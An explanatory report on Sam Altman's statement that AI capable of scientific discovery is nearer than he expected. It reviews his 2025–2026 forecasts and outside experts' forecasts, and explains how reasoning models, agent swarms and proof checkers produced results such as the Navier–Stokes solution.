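# Sam Altman's statement that a machine for scientific discovery is closer than he expected

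## What did Altman say, and what is a machine for scientific discovery?

In November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI capable of discovering new science is closer than he had expected. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman and a group of researchers and investors founded it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It now sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, charges programmers and businesses for access to the AI models behind it, and signs large contracts to deploy those models in companies and governments.

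A machine for scientific discovery is an AI system that produces new and correct scientific knowledge, with people supplying little beyond the question. Scientists have long used computers as tools, but this machine would do most of the thinking between the question and the answer. During 2026, AI systems began to do that for some hard problems in mathematics and computer science, so people now take remarks like Altman's seriously and argue about them.

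Only the gist of Altman's November statement is available. No recording, transcript or dated report of it has turned up, so his exact words are unknown, as are the day, the venue, the questioner and what he said just before and after. This makes the statement hard to interpret, because much depends on what he meant by "discovering".

The gist of Altman's statement compares how near such AI is now with how near he used to think it would be. A critic could dispute either part. A year earlier, OpenAI already expected AI to make small discoveries by 2026 (Business Today, 2025), so his expectations were not low to begin with. The gist also gives no date. "Closer" could mean next spring or the early 2030s, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

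### Other remarks from the same weeks

Altman talked about AI and science repeatedly that autumn, and the words, date and setting of several of those remarks are on record. None of them is the missing statement, but they show what he was thinking about at the time.

On 2 November, Altman spoke at the opening of Adipec, a large oil and gas conference in Abu Dhabi. Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of the Emirati newspaper The National, questioned him, and her newspaper covered the session in Gnana (2026), *'No room for debate' over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*. Altman said that at the start of the year AI "was mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist", and that now it is "mostly smarter than them", according to a news-agency report in The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). He also said that AI had mostly been unable to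 do white-collar jobs, and now could do many parts of them.

Altman didn't say how he measures "smarter", and the word "mostly" leaves a lot of room for exceptions in both halves of the sentence. A system can be better than every living mathematician at finding proofs and still be poor at noticing which anomaly in a data set deserves a month's attention. The setting also matters, because Altman was praising a product in front of a new customer. OpenAI announced partnerships with Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, and the Emirati technology group G42 on the same day.

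Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists*, treated the remark as marketing. He recalled that OpenAI had advertised "PhD-level" intelligence when it released GPT-5 in 2025, and was widely mocked for it. But he conceded that the label had "sort of" come true in 2026 because of the company's mathematical results. He also noted that Altman made the comparison with human scientists in passing, while arguing that people must stay in control of the future.

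The fullest account of the talk is *سام ألتمان من أبوظبي* (2026), an Arabic article in the Emirati daily Al Bayan (البيان). In it, Altman says scientific discovery is what excites him most about AI. He says AI systems have begun in the past few months to solve problems that people had failed to solve. He also says AI could contribute new materials and better turbine designs to the energy business. These claims are more useful than the one about smartness because an outsider can ask which problems AI has solved and whether the solutions hold up.

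A month later, on 1 December, Altman spoke at re:Invent, Amazon Web Services' annual cloud-computing conference in Las Vegas. Moore (2026) took the headline of his report, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, from Altman's remark there. Altman also said that OpenAI's next class of models will be more intelligent than anything else people know of, and will help to extend human knowledge and "discover new science", as worded in an agency report published by Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

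AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, had asked Altman what would change in 2027. 杨 (Yang, 2026), *奥尔特曼：下一代 AI 模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”*, gives a longer version of his answer in Chinese translation. Altman predicted that by 2027 people would realise that anyone with a good idea who learns to work well with AI can make remarkable scientific discoveries. In this version the person has the idea and makes the discovery with the AI's help, whereas in the English report the models themselves seem to make the discoveries. Altman moves between these two descriptions, often within one answer, which is a good reason not to infer much from a single verb. The setting was again commercial, since AWS and OpenAI announced a large expansion of their partnership at the event.

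He went further in a podcast that the venture-capital firm a16z released on 6 December, hosted by Erik Torenberg and a16z co-founder Ben Horowitz. According to the Chinese translation on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he said that today's models can already make entirely new discoveries. He said the next generation will combine enormous computing power with some kind of data loop to invent things that nobody could have invented before, from a video game or a chip to a space elevator. He also imagined a single year of research matching 100 to 1,000 years of progress, as EconoTimes reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*.

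One passage of that interview comes close to the theme of the November statement. Altman said that after using OpenAI's latest unreleased model, he found that people's intuitions about the limits of AI were mostly wrong. A year ago he would have insisted that no machine could prove an encryption scheme unbreakable. Now he takes no position on questions of that kind, according to a second translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). He had moved from thinking such a proof impossible to not knowing, which is weaker than saying it is closer than he expected. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him in English making the same point, that as models become much smarter than people, it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what they can do and how quickly.

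### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in the autumn of 2026. An internal model is one that a company uses itself and has not released. Internal models can be much more capable than released ones. In early September, days before Astra's release, Altman said "Take our word for it" and then that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", as quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

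Outsiders have to take Altman's word for what an unreleased model can do in general, but they can check particular results. If an internal model finds a proof and OpenAI publishes it, any competent mathematician can verify it without access to the model. The proof alone doesn't show how many problems the model failed on, how much the attempt cost, or how much help the model had.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It may try an approach, find a flaw and start again. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as code and search. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the program. An agent swarm is a group of many agents that work on one problem in parallel and share what they find.

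The last term, "checker", means whatever is used to tell a right result from a wrong one, such as a proof-checking program, a test, an experiment or an expert. An AI system that produces a thousand candidate answers is of little use if nobody can tell which are correct. Checkers differ enormously in speed and cost. For example, a computer can verify a fully formal proof without human judgement, while finding out whether a drug works in patients takes a clinical trial.

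### Four things the phrase could mean

People who say that AI will "discover science" may mean any of four things, and some disputes about Altman's remarks come from confusing them.

On the weakest reading, the machine is a tool that speeds up a scientist's work. In November OpenAI described a project on the Standard Model, the physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force between them except gravity. The aim was to define the theory exactly on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. According to OpenAI's *Science* page, GPT-6 Astra "helped turn the idea into a detailed proof". OpenAI thus credits the model with a share of the work, and it calls the resulting definition a candidate. Much of OpenAI's language about science fits this reading. *Our new blog for science* invites researchers to share what they are discovering with AI, and lists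 data analysis, literature searches and planning experiments among the uses. Altman's answer at re:Invent about people with good ideas also plainly supports this reading.

A stronger meaning is a system that solves a problem it is given. One example involves 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of true-or-false variables and a set of conditions, each involving at most three of them, the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can be satisfied at once. The exponential time hypothesis is that, in the worst case, every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*, requiring at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. In October OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) covers this result and two others. Even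 if the hypothesis is false, the best method for 3-SAT could still be far too slow to use. Researchers had stated the hypothesis around the turn of the century and built a good deal of theory on it, so the models didn't have to come up with the question or argue for its importance.

Afterwards, OpenAI recruited outside experts as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". If that is right, a system can answer a question correctly before anyone has gained much understanding from the answer. Such a system still meets the definition of a machine for scientific discovery, which requires new and correct knowledge but lets people supply the question. Some scientists would want a stricter definition.

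Altman's recorded words also support this second reading. His line at Adipec about problems that people had failed to solve describes this kind of system. Days earlier, he had discussed OpenAI's internal experiments on the Navier–Stokes equations with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an interview published as Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. The equations describe how fluids flow and pose one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

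A system that also chooses the problem would be a bigger step. Suppose a laboratory gives a system a fixed amount of computing power and tells it to find something worth knowing about superconductors. The system reads the literature, concludes that a certain class of compounds behaves oddly, comes up with a question that no physicist has asked, and answers it. Choosing good problems is a large part of what makes a great scientist, and it is hard to check because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

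Altman told the Adipec audience about something that sounds similar. According to Al Bayan, he said OpenAI had run 10,000 agents together for four days with no hierarchy or central management, and the agents explored different paths, learned from one another and picked their own tasks. But they could have done this within a project that people chose. In the December podcast, Altman described swarms as many agents attacking the same hard problem, which suggests that people had set the goal. His words leave this third meaning open. His insistence at Adipec that AI should be "a tool built for people" doesn't settle it either, because a tool could propose research questions and leave the decision to its users.

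The most ambitious meaning is a system that runs the whole cycle, including the experiments. Such a system might set out to find a better alloy for turbine blades, have a robotic laboratory cast and test its first attempts, read the measurements, work out why most of the samples cracked, and design the next batch. The "data loop" of the December podcast could describe this, but it could equally describe a program that writes code, tests it and learns from the failures without any laboratory work, and Altman did not say which he meant.

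He was more cautious about medicine. In October he told the interviewer Matthew Berman that he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. He called that an early step, to be followed by testing and a review by the US drug regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. He also expected the methods behind the mathematical results to carry over to biology, materials science and energy, where results are checked by physical experiments.

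It is unclear which of the four Altman meant in November. If he used the word "closer", he implied that the machine had not yet arrived. By then AI was already speeding up scientists and, by his own account, solving problems that people could not. The natural guess is that he meant a system that goes further, by finding its own questions, getting results out of a laboratory, or perhaps just doing for most of science what the October models did for a few problems in mathematics. This is only a guess because it relies on a paraphrase of what he said.

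## What had Altman and others expected, and how have the forecasts fared?

Altman and OpenAI both publicly predicted, several times during 2025, when AI would make scientific discoveries. Their forecasts of what AI would be able to do in science have mostly come true on time or early. Altman's predictions about how quickly companies and workers would change have been less accurate.

### Altman's and OpenAI's own forecasts

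In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He wrote that by 2035 people would "maybe" solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. The 2026 forecast is easy to meet. Altman didn't say how important an insight had to be or who would judge, so one good suggestion to a physicist would arguably count.

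On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman in front of a conference audience. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman calls GPT-5 the first model to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He meant "very tiny things", such as an occasional new idea or useful help with a paper. He said there was "a chance" that GPT-6 would make a leap in science like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in conversation, so that "6 can really do it". When Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do on the morning GPT-6 arrived, Altman suggested typing in the questions the lab was stuck on, in case the model offered an idea or an experiment to run. He was describing a helpful assistant, but less than eleven months later OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

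Eleven days after that interview, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a schedule on a livestream. By September 2026, OpenAI aimed to have what it called an AI research intern, a system that does the work of a junior researcher under direction. By March 2028, it wanted an automated AI researcher that would carry out larger projects by itself. Pachocki described the intern as a way to speed up human research significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman calling the September goal "plausible". He wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal," and said in the same post that OpenAI's systems might make small new discoveries in 2026 and that big ones could follow in 2028.

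OpenAI repeated the forecast about discoveries a little more cautiously in *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. For 2028 and beyond, it was "pretty confident" of systems that could make "more significant discoveries", though it added that it could be wrong. This is the best baseline for Altman's November 2026 statement because it is a written forecast about discovery itself, made a year earlier. It is the company's forecast rather than Altman's own, but he had said nearly the same thing on X nine days before it was published.

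The table lists these forecasts and those Altman has made since October 2026. "Early" means the predicted development arrived before the date he or OpenAI gave.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Score | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" ("likely") | 2026 | Met | AI proofs of famous open problems |
| June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks ("may") | 2027 | Not yet due | |
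| June 2025 | High-energy physics solved ("maybe") | 2035 | Not yet due | |
| 17 October 2025 | GPT-6 "can really do" new science ("a chance") | Release of GPT-6 | Partly met | OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with help on a physics proof |
| 28 October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
| 28 October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | OpenAI reports "strong progress" |
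| 6 November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met, and exceeded | The same proofs |
| 6 November 2025 | "More significant discoveries" ("pretty confident") | 2028 and beyond | Early, in mathematics | The same proofs |
| October 2026 | A candidate treatment for a major disease (a hope) | About the end of 2028 | Not yet due | EconoTimes paraphrases him as saying "within the next couple of years" |
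| 1 December 2026 | The next class of models will help "discover new science" | Release of those models | Not yet due | |
| December 2026 | One year of research could match 100 to 1,000 years of progress | No date | Cannot be scored | EconoTimes reports computing power and institutions as the limits he named |

Three of those scores depend on the same few events. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November. Both results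 are more than very small discoveries. OpenAI had expected significant discoveries from 2028, and the first came almost sixteen months before that year began.

That holds for mathematics. In the same November 2025 document, OpenAI also wrote about faster progress in materials science, drug development and climate modelling, but it gave no dates, so progress in those fields can't be called early.

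The research intern is harder to score, because OpenAI set and defined the goal, then measured and judged its own results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Altman announced the intern at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, where Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead, said the company's models can finish a research task of about a day's length without help over a third of the time (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful attempts.

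Supervisors correct human interns too, so OpenAI's figures fit its definition. By a stricter standard, especially Pachocki's description of a significant speed-up, the answer might still have been "not yet". As evidence of a speed-up, the company mostly offers indirect measures, such as the number of experiments per researcher, and the impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

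Altman gave GPT-6 only "a chance" and never said what "really do it" would look like. OpenAI's own example is the Standard Model proof, where Astra helped with a person's idea. The Navier–Stokes result came from a model that the public couldn't use. The forecast seems partly met, but it was vague enough that a generous judge could call it fully met.

### Where Altman expected too much

In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026, Altman described the opposite mistake. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought it would quickly upend the software industry. But people kept buying from the same companies and wanted to keep using their tools in familiar ways, and he concluded that everyone's timetables, including his own, had been too aggressive. The interview is available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a title that means "we overestimated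 how fast AI would change the world".

He gave himself as an example. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could take over much of his daily routine, yet he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes between messaging apps and keeps to-do lists, much as he did twenty years ago. He also recalled being surprised that people kept going to Blockbuster, the video rental chain, when Netflix would already post them a DVD.

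AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists another of Altman's forecasts, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as "missed". The site is small and has no named author. By September 2026 it had settled only five forecasts, and it picks "the loudest" ones, which probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. Still, its verdict fits what Altman told Senra, that he had expected people to put AI to work sooner than they did.

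He has also been too pessimistic about the technology. As a student he spent a summer in an AI laboratory, where almost nothing worked. A professor told him that deep learning, the method behind every model in this report, was about the surest way to ruin a career. Around 2005 Altman decided AI wasn't ready and went into start-ups, according to Huxiu.

How much each of his two kinds of mistake matters depends on the science. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, whether or not anyone changes their habits, but a new drug also depends on trial organisers, regulators, manufacturers and doctors. Altman's caution about medicine in October suggests that he recognises this.

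### What other people forecast

Most people outside the AI companies expected much slower progress than OpenAI did. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but AI did it 28 years earlier than that.

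Other forecasters did better, though they too were late. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts from industry, universities and policy, who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported early results. The median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% and the most pessimistic quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

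For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4%. The median for the panel's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, was 20.5%. Both figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland pointed out a condition that makes these numbers look a little less bad. A problem counted as "solved" only once the Clay Institute had accepted the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance among mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI came along. Mayland therefore put the chance for 2027 at just 2%. That forecast will probably score very well, because a solution announced in September 2026 can't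 satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027. The rule may also have lowered some people's numbers for 2030, but it explains little of the doubt about 2040, and a delay of a few years can't account for a date as late as 2054.

A stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has been open on the public forecasting site Metaculus since October 2024. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was in the second half of 2035, and forecasters gave about a 27% chance of this happening before 2030. Fewer than 20 people had entered a forecast, and some may not have looked at the page in months, so these figures are weak evidence of what attentive forecasters believed.

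But forecasters seem to have been slow to adjust even after Navier–Stokes. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier."

Current and former heads of technology companies made better forecasts about mathematics. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his laboratory might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. If so, he had the right problem in mind and was wrong about the timing by only a few months, but a competitor solved it first. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted that AI would succeed in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic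 of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Mayland said the biggest influence on his forecast was the public remark by Hassabis, who had inside knowledge. He put the chance for 2030 at 40%, about twice the panel's median. He first had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person". He said forecasters can't know everything, so they have to act as a "bullshit filter". He had expected the other panellists to give the remark more weight, though he thought the Clay rules might explain their caution.

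Company heads' forecasts about AI in general have fared worse. The AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk wrongly forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The heads of the leading companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, a period that has only just begun.

The experts on the panel disagreed with them about that too, giving only a 23% chance to the rapid progress that company heads were forecasting for 2030. In that scenario AI, among other feats, "collapses years-long research into days and weeks", as described in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. They were split again on medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up half of the sales of newly approved US drugs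 in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected a tenth.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert now expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it comes this century at all. The survey used a demanding definition: a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

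The same survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that the best model would complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes, already within the range of the median forecasts for the end of the year.

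Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey on where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The only bad miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a 2025 paper found experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. People seem to forecast reasonably well when they extend a visible trend by a year, but badly when they predict when a machine will first do something.

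Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains why his forecast for mathematics was wrong. He was more optimistic than most, and in March 2025 critics accused him of falling for company hype. Even so, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, so that a model could excel at the first and still be very bad at the second. The gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it could be much larger in other sciences, where nobody can check an answer by reading it.

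Mathematicians were no better prepared, and most have been "shocked and disoriented", in djbinder's words. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago computer scientists like him used to say they should be woken up when AI solves a Millennium problem, because that would be the time to panic. Even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed. He has no patience with people who now say that of course AI can do this and nobody ever denied it. His complaint is fair as far as forecasting goes, because people who pick a new test after AI passes the old one still got the old one wrong, even if they may be right about the new one.

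### How much should Altman's word count?

Altman sees models long before the public does. When most outside forecasters thought a Millennium problem would remain unsolved for years, his company's next internal model was about to settle Navier–Stokes. When he says something is close, he may be describing what he has already watched a model do. Outsiders have reason to give that possibility some weight, as Mayland did with Hassabis.

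Early access to its models didn't let OpenAI forecast far ahead, though. In November 2025 it knew its own training plans and unreleased systems, and it still forecast "very small discoveries" for 2026. Alongside the prize problems, its researchers gave their agents some that they considered easier. One was whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down. OpenAI wrote that the agents "surprised us" by resolving it. Altman is probably well informed about the next few months. OpenAI's longer-range forecasts have been less wrong than those of most outsiders, but on mathematics they were wrong in the same direction.

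Altman's commercial interests are large, and he has been open about some of them. He told Cowen in 2025, "I want to discover new science and figure out a way to monetize that." He expected such work to make OpenAI the most money eventually, according to Conversations with Tyler. OpenAI has to pay for its computing power long before that money arrives. In October 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over the years, and said he was comfortable with the sum because he expected the models' abilities and revenue to grow. If investors and suppliers stopped believing that much better models were on the way, OpenAI would have trouble paying for its data centres. He told CNBC in September 2026 that he had no timetable for selling shares to the public, but belief in much better models would also raise the price of those shares.

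Talk of powerful AI can also hurt OpenAI, because it invites regulation and frightens people. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He could say that without giving anything up. OpenAI provided better evidence that it puts safety first when, that same month, it gave up a product launch by shelving an update to Astra that had done slightly worse on a few evaluations. Overall, though, Altman has more to gain than to lose if people believe that scientific discovery by machine is near.

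AI's progress in science came sooner than Altman forecast, which is the opposite of what we would expect if self-interest had inflated his forecasts. OpenAI may have forecast low on purpose, since companies like to beat their targets and it had just been mocked for overselling GPT-5. But its forecast was bold for the time, when the typical expert gave AI a one-in-five chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2030. OpenAI was also trying to finance $1.4 trillion of computing, so it had little reason to hide a breakthrough it saw coming. The simpler explanation is that people at OpenAI didn't know how soon the breakthrough would come.

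This record covers only about eighteen months, many of the forecasts are not yet due, and the best scores are all in mathematics. Still, it supports the part of Altman's November statement about his own expectations. People often misremember what they used to think, but the company's written forecast shows that it expected significant discoveries only from 2028.

It makes sense to allow extra time for Altman's forecasts about medicine and industry. Todd found that company heads were only a little too optimistic overall, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. If Altman's hope for a treatment candidate "within the next couple of years" were delayed in the same proportion, the candidate would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032 and would still have to go through clinical trials.

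## How does an AI system produce a new scientific result?

AI systems mostly find new results by making many attempts at a problem and discarding the bad ones. A company trains a model that is good enough for some attempts to succeed. It then runs the model for hours or days, often with many copies in parallel, while programs or people sort the right answers from the wrong ones. People still choose most of the problems and have to interpret the answers.

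### Training a model to reason

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous amount of writing, split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), and adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns a good deal of science this way, because predicting the next line of a proof is easier if you can tell what follows from the line before. But it is learning to imitate what people write, and published papers mostly leave out the false starts that led to the result.

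Reinforcement learning then trains the model to get answers right by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the known answer to a problem is 204, and four of the model's 16 attempts reach that answer. A program scores those four as 1 and the other twelve as 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, training adjusts the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to the difference between its score and the average. The tokens of a successful attempt become more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and those of a failed attempt become less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. Over a huge number of problems, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying a small case first or going back when two lines contradict each other.

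An attempt can also reach 204 by a faulty argument and still score 1, which is a serious weakness if the goal is to find proofs. Developers can avoid this by using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and rewarding only the proofs that pass.

OpenAI has published little about how it trained the models behind its best-known results. One of these models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

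### Giving the model time to think

How well a finished model performs depends on its test-time compute, the computing power it uses while working on a problem. Slides for a reinforcement learning course, Stanford CS224R (2026), trace this idea back to games. In 2015 a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Two years later, a successor that did much more planning during play beat professionals. The Go program AlphaGo Zero was superhuman when it searched through possible moves, but not when it played without searching.

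Early chatbots answered almost at once, for less than a penny per query, which left a lot of room to spend more time and money on each answer. OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, let its model think for hours instead of seconds. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits the team's breakthrough to that change.

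Noam Brown is an OpenAI researcher who worked on the poker programs and later on reasoning models. In a September interview, Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, he said that models do better on basically any reasoning test when they have longer to think, much as a student does better in an exam with five hours than with five minutes. A single test score can therefore mislead. In a talk abstract, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes plotting a model's performance against the computing power it uses, since a problem that looks out of reach with ten dollars of computing may be solvable with ten thousand dollars' worth.

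Brown said nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI runs many agents at once, as a company hires a team. He called this less efficient than one long train of thought, because no single agent has all the information.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's largest known swarm of agents worked. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Its agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group.

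The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved by proving either that the fluid's motion always stays smooth or that it can break down. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the first task and others the second. If every agent had tried to prove the false statement, no amount of computing power would have produced a valid proof.

About 100 agents then settled the easier, related question about the Euler equations in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. Later they used Codex to share the most useful findings from each group with the others, including the group that succeeded. That group reached its answer about 88 hours after the first agents started,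 and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The 10,000 agents in the winning effort used about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. On average, each agent used about 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. Patel calculated that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time thinking to get through that many tokens. The comparison is loose because many agents probably repeated each other's work.

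In a fuller transcript of the interview, available in Chinese (许 (Xu), *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*), Brown says the benefit of using a swarm of agents depends on the task. Mathematics and web research split up well, he said, but 10,000 agents would be little better than one at writing a novel. In tests he describes, four agents finish in about half the time one agent needs, so the user pays twice as much for a faster answer. Sixteen agents are a little less efficient still. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 a group of Anthropic's agents beat a single one by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks.

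OpenAI has never run one agent alone on Navier–Stokes for comparison, and Brown said that careful experiments with 10,000 agents would cost too much. He gives the swarm less than 10% of the credit and says the success came mainly from a very strong general model. Multi-agent systems are his specialty, so he had an incentive to give them more credit.

### Why the checker matters so much

A model that rarely solves a problem can still be likely to solve it at least once over many attempts. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others. The chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.995%.

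But someone has to identify the right answers. On average, the 10,000 attempts contain 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, and a good model's wrong proof can look very much like a right one. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes 1% of the wrong ones. It will pass about 100 wrong answers along with the 10 right ones, so about ten of every eleven answers it passes will be wrong. The table shows how much this proportion depends on the checker's error rate.

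| Wrong answers that the checker passes | False results | True results | Share of passed results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 10 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Extra attempts don't improve these shares, but a better model does. With 100,000 attempts, the first checker would pass about 100 true results and 1,000 false ones. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the same checker would pass 1,000 true results and only 90 false ones from 10,000 attempts, which fits Brown's view that the model matters more than the swarm. It also helps if the model returns "no answer" when it can't find a solution, because nobody has to check that attempt. According to Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's olympiad team trained its model to do this.

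This is why progress came first in mathematics and computer science. Lean can check thousands of candidate proofs with no human effort, and it almost never accepts a wrong one. It can also score attempts during training, so these fields get better models as well as better ways to filter out wrong answers. In 许's transcript, Brown similarly said that progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking and that its results are easy to verify.

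In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models write programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind said the system's main limitation is that it needs such an evaluator.

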